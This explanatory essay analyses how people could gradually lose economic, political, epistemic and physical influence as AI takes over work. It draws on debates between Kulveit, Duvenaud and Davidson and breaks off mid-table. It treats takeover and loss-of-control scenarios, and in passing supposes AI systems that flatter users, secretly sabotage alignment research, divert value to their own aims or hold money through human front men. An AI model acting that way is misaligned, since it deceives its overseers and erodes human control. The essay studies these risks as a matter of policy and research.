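# Which kinds of influence people need to keep as AI advances

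## What counts as human influence

People influence their societies through their work, their votes, what they know and say, and the force and resources they command. Much of this influence exists because factories, ministries, newspapers and armies have always needed people to run them. If advanced artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most of the work and make most of the decisions, people may lose some of their influence and keep the rest. Researchers disagree about which losses would matter, partly because they use "power", "control" and "disempowerment" to mean different things.

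To see which kinds of influence might protect people, imagine a woman in a rich country some decades from now, when AI systems run the ministries and the factories. She has a vote but no job, and lives comfortably on a state payment and income from shares. One year the government halves the state payment. She cannot strike, because no employer needs her. She can vote for another party, which helps if the next government can make the ministries act differently. She can read the budget to see whether the cut was necessary, but AI systems wrote it and an AI system would explain it to her. She can join a crowd outside the ministry, but what happens then depends largely on who commands the police, or the machines that have taken over police work. Her shares are safe as long as a court upholds her ownership of them.

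### Four kinds of influence

The table lists four kinds of influence. Its last column draws on *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), an article on AI and constitutional design that describes, for each form of power, what ordinary people hold as distinct from states and companies.

| Kind | What it is | An everyday example | What ordinary people hold |
|---|---|---|---|
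| Economic | The power to shape what an economy produces and who gets it, through work, ownership or spending | A nurse gets a raise by threatening to move to another hospital | Labour, consumer demand, enterprise |
| Political | The power to shape binding collective decisions, through votes, office, legal rights or organised protest | Parents vote out a school board | Voting, collective action, jury service |
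| Epistemic | The power to form one's own accurate beliefs, judge what institutions and AI systems do, and shape what others believe | A patient gets a second opinion and can follow the reasoning | Expertise, shared knowledge, cultural norms, civil movements, the arts |
| Physical | Command of armed force, and of the land, energy and machines on which everything else runs | The staff of a power station can switch it off | Mass mobilisation, civil resistance, self-defence |

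Others classify these forms of influence differently. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count five, because they separate control over facts and data from control over the stories people tell about them. The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, names ideological, economic, military and political power. His ideological power centres on meaning, norms and ritual, and the medieval Catholic Church is the main example. Epistemic influence, as defined here, gives more weight to telling true from false, which people need to do to judge a machine's work.

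Physical influence is separate from political influence here because armies have often been separate from the state. *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, Domhoff's summary of Mann's theory, describes this history. The earliest states had little or no military capability. Most later states did not control every armed force on their territory, and some conquering armies did not answer to any state. Even an army under official state control usually remains a separate organisation, which is why generals can overthrow governments.

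These kinds of influence overlap. A strike is economic because it stops production, and it is also political when the strikers want a law. A newspaper is a business that also shapes what people believe. The owner of a dam has economic influence through legal title, while the engineers in its control room have physical influence. This overlap makes it harder to learn from history, because when a group of strikers won the vote, it is often hard to tell which kind of influence was responsible.

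### Formal and effective power

Formal power is what a person may decide by law or title, while effective power is what they can actually bring about. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of how the two can differ even when nobody breaks a rule.

A superior has the right to choose among several projects, and a subordinate makes proposals. At the start neither knows what the projects are worth. The superior looks into the matter and learns the answer with probability *E*; the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. If she knows, she picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If she does not know and he does, she approves his favourite, because some of the projects are bad and a blind choice could land on one of them. His favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α*, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how far the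 two want the same thing. Before she subtracts the cost of her own enquiries, she can expect

*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B*

Suppose *B* is 100, *e* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.5. A superior who informs herself nine times in ten can expect 94.5. If she has time to do so only once in ten, she can expect 50.5, and the other nine times she approves whatever the subordinate proposes or, if he is uninformed too, does nothing. Her right to overrule him is the same in both cases. If their aims are closer, with *α* at 0.9, the ill-informed superior can expect 82.9. She is then nearly as well off as the diligent one, though she still decides very little. This difference between getting good results and making the decisions comes up throughout the debate about AI.

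According to Aghion and Tirole, subordinates gain effective power when their superior has too many matters to supervise, when decisions are urgent, or when several superiors must agree before they can intervene. A parliament that oversees AI-run ministries would probably face all three conditions. In their model, closer supervision also leads subordinates to put less effort into finding good projects, because they expect their superior to overrule them.

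Two of the assumptions fit a company better than a society run by AI. One is that the subordinate's favourite proposal always does the superior some good. The other is that the superior can reject every proposal and lose only the benefit it would have brought. An AI system with bad aims could propose something harmful, and a country that had dismissed its own administrators could not simply refuse every proposal and wait.

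Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe an automated fraud detector at the British Department for Work and Pensions that wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims. Officials kept their posts and titles, but claimants had no meaningful way to contest the result because the staff they dealt with relied on the same opaque output.

People can also deliberately create a gap between formal and effective power. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), an elite that loses legal power has a reason to invest in other means of getting its way, which can partly or fully offset the loss. One possible result is what they call captured democracy, in which democratic government survives but still chooses economic institutions that favour the elite.

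### How much, by whom and for how long

A loss of influence can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions, while in absolute disempowerment they can no longer secure even their basic needs. The woman whose payment was halved has so far suffered relative disempowerment. Either could result from gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in many small steps and humans lose influence without a sudden seizure of power.

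It also matters who holds the influence that others lose. A few people may end up with most of it, which is concentration of power. Aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its principals want, offers no protection against this if the principals are the directors of one company or the members of one government. It is also possible that nobody ends up with the lost influence. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they point out that disruption alone can cause people to lose it, without any AI gaining it. They also argue that humanity might keep control over the things people care about, such as a dependable food supply, without having control over AI systems. Whether people are "in control" therefore depends on which people and which level of goal one has in mind.

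How long a loss of influence lasts also matters. People often delegate decisions to doctors, pilots and civil servants, and they can usually change their minds. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve the term permanent disempowerment for cases where people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Delegating to AI is not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, a replacement for the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. In 2020 the British government cancelled school-leaving exams and used an algorithm to assign grades. As Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recount, the algorithm marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, the public protested, and the government went back to teachers' assessments. This was easy to do because the teachers still knew how to assess pupils.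 The same protest might have achieved much less in a country that had stopped training teachers.

It is hard to prove that a loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that this requires explaining why recovery would stay out of reach, since a failure to recover by some date is not enough.

### Power to and power over

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) gives a careful account of what disempowerment could consist of. He writes about AI systems that actively seize power, but his distinctions also apply to slower changes. He distinguishes "power to", the capacity to do a broad range of things, from "power over", the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Having power over people does not necessarily disempower them. A good basketball coach, for example, decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent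 and for their benefit.

Bales uses these notions to derive three ways people could lose out. Domination is illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation is the loss of their power to build a good life, which includes food and shelter as well as friendships and meaningful pursuits. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss, as a species, of influence over the shape of civilisation. A human dictator who ruled through AI would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, because one human would still have that influence. Anyone worried about concentration of power therefore needs another term for what happens to everyone else.

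With domination, one party's gain is by definition another's loss. This isn't true of "power to", so many people are wrong to assume that humans must lose power if AI gains it. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer gains wealth, and the patients gain years of life. People usually expect AI systems to seek power because money, technology and resources help with almost any goal, but this is a reason to expect them to seek "power to". An argument that humans will lose as a result needs further steps. For instance, AI systems might take resources that people need, or they might control people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering.

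Bales finds that each step depends on certain conditions. The labour-and-interference route works only in a middle range of capability, where AI systems are strong enough to overpower people but still have something to gain or fear from them. Even then, trade may serve the systems better than force. The severe outcomes become likely mainly if some systems have goals that are unlimited in time or scale. He considers the arguments for these conditions speculative and the matter unsettled, and he largely sets aside the question of how bad each form of disempowerment would be.

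One of his cases shows how widely the three forms can diverge. Humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation in which humans have no say. Nobody is hungry or takes orders, but humanity is left out of almost everything that happens from then on. The woman in the opening case is in a different position. She can still build a decent life, but whoever directs the ministries could take away most of her income. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's view of freedom, such power can amount to domination even if its holder never uses it.

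### What a good transition would require

Which kinds of influence people need depends on what they want from the transition to an economy run by AI. A "good transition" can mean at least four things. The least demanding is survival, which might require only that those who control weapons and energy, whether few or many, want humanity to continue. Material welfare also requires a claim on what the machines produce, which could rest on ownership, a legal right or somebody's lasting goodwill. Freedom requires that people can refuse, leave, object and appeal, so goodwill alone is not enough. A say in the long-run future requires effective political influence and enough understanding to use it well.

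Human welfare and human influence don't always go together. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a large and healthy population could be permanently disempowered, while a catastrophe with enormous loss of life could leave the survivors able to rebuild. People also disagree about whether permanent disempowerment would be a disaster. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, grants that some such futures could look like a utopia, with happy people managed by benevolent AI. One objection it lists is that such a future might be as good as any other, or nearly so. Someone who cares only about welfare can accept that future if the AI is sure to stay benevolent, but someone who values influence for its own sake cannot accept it even then.

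### Three questions for each kind of influence

Does losing it harm people directly? Can another kind replace it? Can it win back the others once people have lost them?

Direct harm is easy to confuse with indirect harm. Losing a job, for example, hurts most people because they lose their wages. If they kept receiving the money, much of the harm would disappear. The remaining harm might be a loss of bargaining power or of a sense of purpose.

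Domhoff reports Mann's view that each form of power can turn into any other and that none is always primary. Money buys political influence, and armies capture states. If so, a person short of one kind of power could make up for it with another. But how easily one kind turns into another varies a great deal. By Domhoff's account, European merchants in the Middle Ages gained considerable independence among small, weak states, while Chinese traders remained under state control. Military technique can also affect this. Between 1302 and 1315, infantry with spears defeated mounted nobles in a series of battles, and the nobles then had to turn to the state for an army to protect their lands.

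Some political philosophers want conversion to be difficult. The encyclopedia entry *Complex Equality (Walzer)* describes the ideal in Michael Walzer's book *Spheres of Justice* that having more of one good, such as money, should not bring advantage in other spheres, such as office. Barriers between spheres would protect the woman's vote from people richer than she is, but would also stop her from using money to regain a say if she lost her vote.

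Whether one kind of influence can win back another is a stricter test than whether it can replace it. A state payment can replace a wage, in that it buys the same groceries, and still be useless for recovering a cancelled election. A vote that changes what ministries do could restore the payment. It is less clear whether epistemic influence can win back the other kinds. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call it "upstream" of the rest because data and knowledge feed into market advantage, the evidence that policymakers select, and military targeting. They argue this from examples without testing it, and the examples mostly concern actors who already have markets, offices or weapons to apply their knowledge to. The woman may work out that the cut to her payment was unnecessary, but to get the money back she still needs a vote that counts, an employer who depends on her work, or a crowd that the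 police will not clear.

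## The argument that losing useful work undermines every other kind of influence

The woman whose government halved her payment had already lost the influence that comes with a job. She still had her vote, her judgement, her shares and the crowd outside the ministry. In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that these would weaken too once nobody needed her work. They first published the argument in January 2025 and introduced the term gradual disempowerment. They think people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tried to take it, whereas most earlier accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden seizure of power.

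They reason in six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states shape people's lives. At present they serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and buying, and they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thought, both protections weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
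5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a loss of influence over one makes losses in the others more likely.
6. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and they cannot reverse the change. In the extreme case they cannot even feed themselves.

### Control and dependence

The argument depends on the second step. People exercise explicit control when they vote, go to court, protest or choose what to buy. Others' dependence on their work protects them even when they do none of these things. A government that wants a productive country has to keep its workers reasonably healthy, educated and free to move about, whichever party they support.

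| | Explicit control | Dependence on people |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Consumers choose what to buy, and owners choose what to fund | Firms need workers and managers |
| Culture | People choose what to read, believe and pass on | Ideas need living people to carry them |
| State | Citizens vote, sue and protest | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers |

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours he thinks that Canadian health officials would have preferred longer lockdowns during the COVID pandemic, and that the government ended them because the economy needed people back at work. He also cited New Brunswick, which banned private walks in the woods during a season of forest fires but let industry carry on there. He sees both as cases where people kept the freedoms that the economy required.

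Many voters also disliked the lockdowns, so the government may have been responding to explicit control instead. The argument faces this difficulty more generally. People in modern democracies have had both votes and useful work, so it is hard to tell how well votes alone would protect them.

A government's dependence on its people guarantees them very little by itself. Duvenaud observes that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. But he considers this minimum more reliable than any constitution. He would not be very afraid of a government of machines that still needed people, and would be much more afraid of a human government that did not.

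Kulveit and colleagues expect consumer spending and voting both to weaken as protections because the two are connected. A shopper influences production in proportion to what she can spend, which for most people depends on a wage. A vote changes a policy only if officials carry out the new one. Clerks and soldiers who do the work of government can refuse an order they find outrageous, and a ruler has to take this into account. If AI systems do that work instead, the ruler may not have to persuade anyone.

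### What would happen in the economy, culture and the state

Many economists doubt that people will run out of paid work. They cite comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in the work for which it gives up the least other output. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks the costs of employing people could outweigh the gains. Suppose a person's work is worth two dollars an hour to a firm run by AI, but checking it and waiting for it costs the firm three. The firm would lose money even if the person worked for nothing. Duvenaud points out that employers already turn away some cheap labour. They would not want to hire twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour, for example, even if the law allowed it.

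People could lose useful work without anyone disliking them. A hospital that kept human surgeons after machines had become safer would put its patients at risk. Firms that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to faster rivals. Investors would then have less reason to pay for universities and training, so people would become less able to take the work back.

Duvenaud expects the first stage to be pleasant for most people, because goods and services would become much better and cheaper. They would live well even as they lost relative power. He worries about a later stage, when the machine economy has doubled in size many times and land or energy becomes scarce. A family's acre of land could then support a great deal of machine activity, and others might come to see the family's use of it as selfish. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the Earth holds a tiny part of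 the resources in space, so AI systems would give up almost nothing by leaving people a share. Duvenaud replied that somebody has to be able to make such a promise and enforce it. A city with a single government can protect a forest for the monkeys that live there, but if the city grows plot by plot, some neighbour would always gain by taking the next piece.

The cultural part of the argument is about what people believe and want. In the past, ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out with them. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he describes it, rejected violence and sex. A country whose machines did all the work could stay rich and well defended while its people did badly, so harmful ideas could last much longer. AI systems would also produce much of what people read and watch, and might eventually pass ideas to one another without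 any human reading them.

Culture also provides the clearest example of AI following bad incentives more effectively. People who make clickbait often know it is worthless, and viewers often regret the time they spend watching it. An AI that faithfully served each producer would still help them all make more of it, because a producer who switched to longer educational videos would lose viewers to those who didn't.

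Duvenaud also mentions that OpenAI tried to retire an older model, GPT-4o, when it released GPT-5. Many users had formed close relationships with GPT-4o, and the company gave way to their protests. Nobody had planned this attachment, but it led OpenAI to spend resources on keeping an AI system running. Duvenaud himself says this is weak evidence of disempowerment, because people got the model they wanted.

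A government that taxes machine-run firms and staffs its offices and army with AI would lose little if its citizens became sick, uneducated or angry. Some oil states are already partly in this position. Such a government might even come to see free citizens as a threat. Duvenaud imagines a country where people live on a basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, and can become richer only by pressing the government to give their group more at other groups' expense. If 30 or 40 percent of the population had time to block roads all day, a government that now tolerates protest might decide that it no longer could.

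Wiblin saw a tension in this argument, because people would lose political influence just when they had more time and better tools for protest than ever. Duvenaud answered that the government would crack down on protesters because they were effective. His answer assumes that the government would win, which depends on how much physical influence the protesters have. In 2022, Canadian truckers protested against a vaccine rule by driving to the capital and staying for weeks, honking their horns, which they could do because they had trucks.

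### How one loss leads to others

In road haulage, for example, the losses could reinforce one another. A large firm replaces its drivers with AI, and the money it used to spend on wages now goes to its owners and its AI supplier. The drivers can no longer stop deliveries by striking, and their union loses its members and their dues. The firm uses some of its savings to lobby against a rule that a person must supervise every fleet. It faces weaker opposition than before, and the government has a new reason to listen because it now collects less tax from drivers and more from the firm. AI-written news and advice may also present the rule as outdated. When the government drops the rule, other firms can replace their supervisors too, and the next round of lobbying meets even less resistance.

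Each link is plausible, but the outcome depends on how strong the links are. Suppose that every 100 jobs replaced lead, through lobbying and weaker rules, to 100·*g* further replacements, and that these have the same effect in turn. If *g* is below 1, the total is

*100 / (1 − g)*

The process stops at 200 jobs if *g* is 0.5 and at 1,000 if *g* is 0.9. It continues until no jobs are left to replace only if *g* is 1 or more. Kulveit and colleagues describe the links without estimating their strength, so they show that a runaway loss is possible but not how likely it is.

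Feedback can also work in people's favour. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well to begin with, and Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) asks why they would not keep one another that way. For example, people with money can pay for culture that is good for them and support politicians who protect their money. One of the paper's authors replied that close links between the three do not guarantee this, and that they could just as easily go wrong together. This author mainly feared that people would come to believe in handing AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. Davidson accepted that ordinary competition could push culture in that direction even before people had lost any economic influence.

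### Would anyone stay in charge?

Davidson, who has also studied how a small group could use AI to stage a coup, wrote his reply after a couple of days with the paper and calls it very rough. His main objection is that the convincing versions of the story turn into one of two more familiar problems, misaligned AI or concentration of power. In the second, AI obeys the people who control it, and they keep their power. If those people are a few owners, executives and officials, most others may lose their influence, but humanity as a whole does not.

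He can imagine all humans losing power even if researchers solve the technical problem of alignment. He guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He gives no absolute probability, and he bases the ratio on his judgement of the arguments, not on a model or data.

Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that the argument holds even if AI is aligned in the usual sense, meaning that it does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between the developer's wishes tolerably well. In Kulveit's view, the argument would fail only if "aligned" meant something far more demanding, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection.

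He also asked whom a government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, and citizens and the rest of the state would fight that. He thinks the systems would more likely serve the institution. The people at the top would then approve what the systems proposed and become figureheads, much as the King now has little say over many things the British state does in his name. Kulveit believes that even today, people who formally run large organisations are often closer to being the organisations' servants.

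In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who lacks the time to inform herself approves whatever her subordinate proposes. People could lose influence to AI systems in the same way, without any rebellion. A minister might have AI systems that draft the tax rules, forecast their effects and answer her questions about them. She could overrule them whenever she liked, but doing so without understanding the matter would risk making things worse, so she might hardly ever do it.

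Davidson was not persuaded. He asked why the minister would not see what was happening and change the systems' instructions. He added that if the systems served the state, they should pursue its official purposes, which include protecting its people. Kulveit's comparison explains how a person can keep an office while losing control of it, but not why hundreds of powerful people would all let this happen when they could ask a truthful AI about it.

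Another co-author gave a different reason why the objection might fail. Researchers might find out how to build aligned AI, but it might be slower or more expensive than the alternatives, and competition could then stop people from using it. The AI in use would be misaligned even though the technical problem had been solved. Davidson would count this as a misalignment story, but when deciding what to prevent, the label matters less than the fact that a technical solution would not be enough.

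Davidson also tried to build the best case for the paper himself. He imagined a world with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. The companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down distant risks. People come to believe things that excuse what they are doing, such as that AI has as much right to resources as they do. None of the AI systems is trying to seize power, but eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that give their users a tiny benefit and divert more than 99 percent of the value to the systems' own aims.

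He found this story coherent but unlikely, partly because such half-aligned AI might not last. Millions of AI researchers, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, would have years to improve it. They would probably make progress if they were honest, and if they were secretly sabotaging the work, the story would become one of AI takeover. He then considered a version in which alignment is solved but companies stop selling truthful AI because its answers embarrass them, and eventually lose access to it themselves. He found this version more convincing than he had expected, but still thought the danger small, since AI has to be accurate wherever customers can check it and the companies' own staff would want correct answers.

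### Could leaders agree to stop?

If Davidson is right that a few dozen people would control the main governments and AI companies, they might agree to slow down before they lost control. Truthful AI advisers would warn them of the danger. He compares their situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation between rivals.

Suppose two governments decide each year whether to hold back or race ahead with AI. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. A government that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. In a single year, racing is better whatever the other side does. But if one breach ends the agreement for good, a cheat gets 5 once and 1 in every later year, while a government that keeps the agreement gets 3 every year. Let *δ* be the value today of a payoff that comes one year later, as a share of its full value. Holding back is then at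 least as good if

*3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)*

which is true whenever *δ* is 0.5 or more. Governments that care about the future can therefore keep such an agreement, provided they can detect cheating and a single year's lead does not settle the contest.

Several of the replies amount to doubts about these conditions. One author thought that some leaders would gladly accept a hundred years of wealth and power even if their AI took over afterwards. Such leaders have a low *δ*, and their choices put pressure on rivals who care more about the long run. The same author noted that the parties must divide the gains from cooperation, and that no division is obviously correct. Davidson himself raised the problem that one country's AI could verify another's only by inspecting the code and data behind it, which the second country might refuse to allow for fear of revealing secrets.

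Duvenaud considers good AI advice the biggest reason for hope but doubts that it would be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to stop it, as he thinks happened before the First World War. He also doubts that governments would let ordinary people have AI that fully served its users, because such AI could organise a very effective protest or a coup. Officials might keep that AI for themselves and allow everyone else a restricted version.

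Davidson also suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests, which again raises the question of who gets which AI. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, accepts that such representatives would help a little. In a purely illustrative example, he supposes that individuals now hold 60 percent of the power to pursue goals in the world, and that companies and states hold 20 percent each. Companies and states would get AI representatives too, and could afford better ones.

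A person who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are human, and she or her own lawyer may outwit them. If AI systems argued the case instead, a cheap one would have little chance against one with far more computing power. The company's many AI systems could also work closely together, while individuals' AI systems would have different aims and struggle to coordinate. Kulveit concludes that people would still need something like a state whose purpose was to strengthen its citizens. He admits that nobody has a good theory of how AI systems of unequal ability would bargain with each other.

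An agreement between presidents and chief executives would protect the leaders' own power. It would prevent the outcome in which no human is in charge, but it would not give the woman whose payment was halved any say in what they decided.

### Who shapes what people want

Davidson thinks people would keep control of culture as long as they had most of the money. That depends on whether owning capital can replace earning wages. AI might produce the films and books, but people would choose which to pay for. He also expects culture to correct itself, because people who let AI content exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly and others would copy those who were flourishing.

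Kulveit replied that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. Whoever produces most of the culture therefore influences what buyers will want. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts that people in India and Pakistan run for the small income from posts. He said these posts influence right-wing debate in the United States and even the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people writing them. He did not measure this influence, but the example shows how an idea can reach a rich person without money being spent to promote it.

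Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produced the culture. This may not help much if the owners are shareholders in companies that compete for attention, since people already produce clickbait for money. A commenter on his post made a stronger point in his favour, that there may be a limit to how engaging content can be and AI might get close to it cheaply. If so, groups that defended human interests could compete with only 1 percent of the spending, and people could choose the message they preferred. Nobody yet knows whether persuasion has such a limit.

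### Would people resist in time?

A slow loss of influence gives people time to notice it. Davidson argues that people will understand the problem much better once it has begun, and will have powerful AI to help them and an enormous incentive to act if everyone is losing. He therefore sees less reason to work on it now than on sudden takeovers, which might leave no time to respond. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, lists measures voters could demand, such as banning AI from critical sectors, letting AI-run corporations grow only if they have a record of trustworthy conduct, or requiring developers to train AI in varied ways so that the systems do not all share the same goals.

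Politicians have begun to propose limits on AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in the politics of 33 parliaments, cites a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on AI data centres in the United States. Duvenaud predicts that every politician will claim to be on the side of human workers, but that none will have a workable way to slow automation while other countries press ahead. He adds that voters rarely get a direct say on matters governments consider vital, and that nobody held a referendum on building nuclear weapons.

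The time available could also end suddenly. Duvenaud thinks people's hold on the state will most likely weaken slowly at first, and then something faster, such as a coup, will follow once machines do most of the army's work. He describes a race in which people's influence declines while AI makes it easier for large groups to coordinate. The outcome depends on whether people can coordinate before they have lost too much influence to affect it.

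Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenario for leaving out resistance almost entirely. He examined it alongside a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and found that both include feedback that reinforces the danger but none that slows or reverses it. People appear in them as onlookers, although people have often organised against the effects of new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI.

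This criticism changes the haulage example. Suppose that replacing 100 jobs leads, through lobbying, to the replacement of 90 more, but that the layoffs also provoke protests that save 50. Then *g* falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the process stops after about 167 jobs are replaced instead of 1,000. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because their institutions differ, as does how strictly they regulate AI. He thinks AI could split societies into a bloc that lives off the technology and a bloc that it has pushed aside. Even the fear of very advanced AI might set off a political upheaval that changes the course of AI development before anyone builds such a system.

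He acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at. He accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues did consider revolution, though only in passing, and assumed that security forces equipped with AI would hold it off.

The screenwriters in Jedlička's examples could bargain because the studios needed scripts, a kind of dependence that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. The machine-breakers relied on physical force, and soldiers defeated them. Jedlička's criticism is therefore most convincing for the early years, while employers still need many of their workers and governments still need human police and soldiers, and less convincing for a country that has already automated those jobs.

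### Which steps hold up

The claim that people lose a real protection when nobody needs them has largely survived the debate. Davidson accepts it for most of the population. He agrees that governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose work had no value, and that culture could drift in directions that the need for productive people used to rule out. The claim so far rests on reasoning and anecdote, so it is unclear how much of people's present security comes from being needed and how much from votes and laws.

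It is less certain that explicit control would fade as well. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why votes and purchases might count for less, but they would not lose their influence as soon as the jobs disappeared, and people could use that influence to protect their position while it lasted. It is similarly uncertain whether losses in one area would spread to others. The areas are linked, but the links can also help people keep their influence, and resistance weakens the links by an unknown amount.

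The argument's final step, that all of humanity permanently loses its influence, is the weakest. It requires either misaligned AI or people failing for a long time to cooperate despite strong reasons to do so. It must also meet Sienicki and Sienicki's condition that no realistic means of recovery remains. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep even a small share of the economy's income.

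Most people could lose nearly all their influence without that final step. Davidson considers extreme concentration of power far more likely than the loss of all human control, and he agrees that this concentration could happen through the same slow process, without anyone setting out to seize power. Citizens outside the ruling group would be vulnerable in much the same way in either case, because those who governed them would not need their work, taxes or military service.

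## Whether owning capital can replace earning wages

People who own capital, such as shares, farmland or houses they rent out, already receive income without working for it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson doubts that people as a whole would lose their economic influence, mainly because they would still receive this income after losing their jobs. He argues that if machines do all the work, the money that used to go to workers goes to whoever owns the machines, and by default the owners are people.

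Davidson also considers what would happen if AI systems earned money. Anyone with enough chips can run more copies of an AI, so competition between copies could push their wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If AI systems did earn more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50 percent and pass the money to people. AI advisers could invest on people's behalf, much as venture capitalists do for their clients, so owners would not have to understand the new economy themselves. He sees no reason why competition would force people to let AI own anything. An owner could leave an AI to run a business without supervision, as fast as any rival, and still keep the profit.

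Commenters questioned several of these steps. One pointed out that companies also face competition, yet some earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain lasting advantages. Davidson granted that AI wages would probably stay a little above running costs. Another objection was that his reasoning implied monkeys would have nothing to fear from an economy of poor humans. He answered that no part of the human economy produces goods for monkeys, whereas people would have nearly all the spare money and so would be the AI economy's customers. Taxing AI might also be as hard as taxing multinational companies, because an AI business could disguise its own consumption as investment.

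### Five ways for owners to lose ground

In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit cited the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks that owning all the capital at the start would not keep people in charge. Millidge compares them to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost its dominance.

The kind of capital that earns high returns can change. Before industrialization, capital was mostly farmland, and its yield was well known. Factories and railways then earned far more and could expand far faster, and many of the people who built them had started with little. Someone who now owns a house and a pension may find that the high returns come from computing hardware, AI systems or something not yet invented.

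The obvious defence is to own a little of everything, but this is hard. Index funds hold large listed companies, but in a technological upheaval most of the growth goes to new firms in a few sectors. Outsiders can rarely buy into these firms early, and when they can, middlemen take a cut at every stage. Some of the fastest-growing firms hardly need investors because they fund their expansion from profits.

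Owners also don't capture all the value their property creates. Suppose people own every computer and rent them to independent AI businesses at $10 an hour. A business that can earn $11 from the hour keeps $1, and one that can earn $30 keeps $20. The owners could capture all the value only if they knew what an hour was worth to each business and could charge it that amount. A landlord in a farming village came close to this, because everyone knew what a field would produce. In a fast-changing economy, the AI businesses would know much more about their prospects than the people renting computers to them.

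These businesses can reinvest what they keep, so their growth dilutes the original owners' share, and faster growth dilutes it sooner. Finally, owners have little control over managers. Managers know the business from the inside, while a person with a tiny stake in 500 companies has no reason to study any of them. AI managers would know even more and work faster.

In the Industrial Revolution, the newcomers who gained at the aristocracy's expense were other people. New kinds of capital and closed investment rounds could likewise move wealth from a homeowner to an early investor in a chip company without reducing what humanity owns. Humanity's share of wealth falls only if AI systems can keep money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) mentions several ways this could happen: governments might recognise AI systems as legal persons,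 or an AI might act through human front men or operate illegally.

Davidson's proposal that AI advisers invest for everyone partly solves the problem of owning a little of everything. A reply posted on Kulveit's behalf noted that, however good their advice, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. But these legal restrictions would also exclude most AI systems, as the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* brought out, so they are better evidence that a few people would get most of the gains than that AI would.

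### How fast the human share would shrink

A simple calculation shows how dilution works. Suppose people own all the capital at the start and the total then doubles ten times. During each doubling, capital earns a return equal to its own value. People keep and reinvest a fraction *k* of the return on what they own. AI systems keep the rest, and reinvest all of it along with the return on their own capital. After *n* doublings, human wealth has grown by a factor of

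*(1 + k)ⁿ*

and the human share of all capital is

*((1 + k) / 2)ⁿ*

The table gives the results for ten doublings. Its last column changes one assumption, so that a government takes half of all AI income in every round and gives it to people, who invest it.

| Part of the return people keep | Growth in human wealth | Human share of capital | Lowest possible share with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
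| 100% | 1,024-fold | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 613-fold | 60% | 91% |
| 50% | 58-fold | 6% | 67% |

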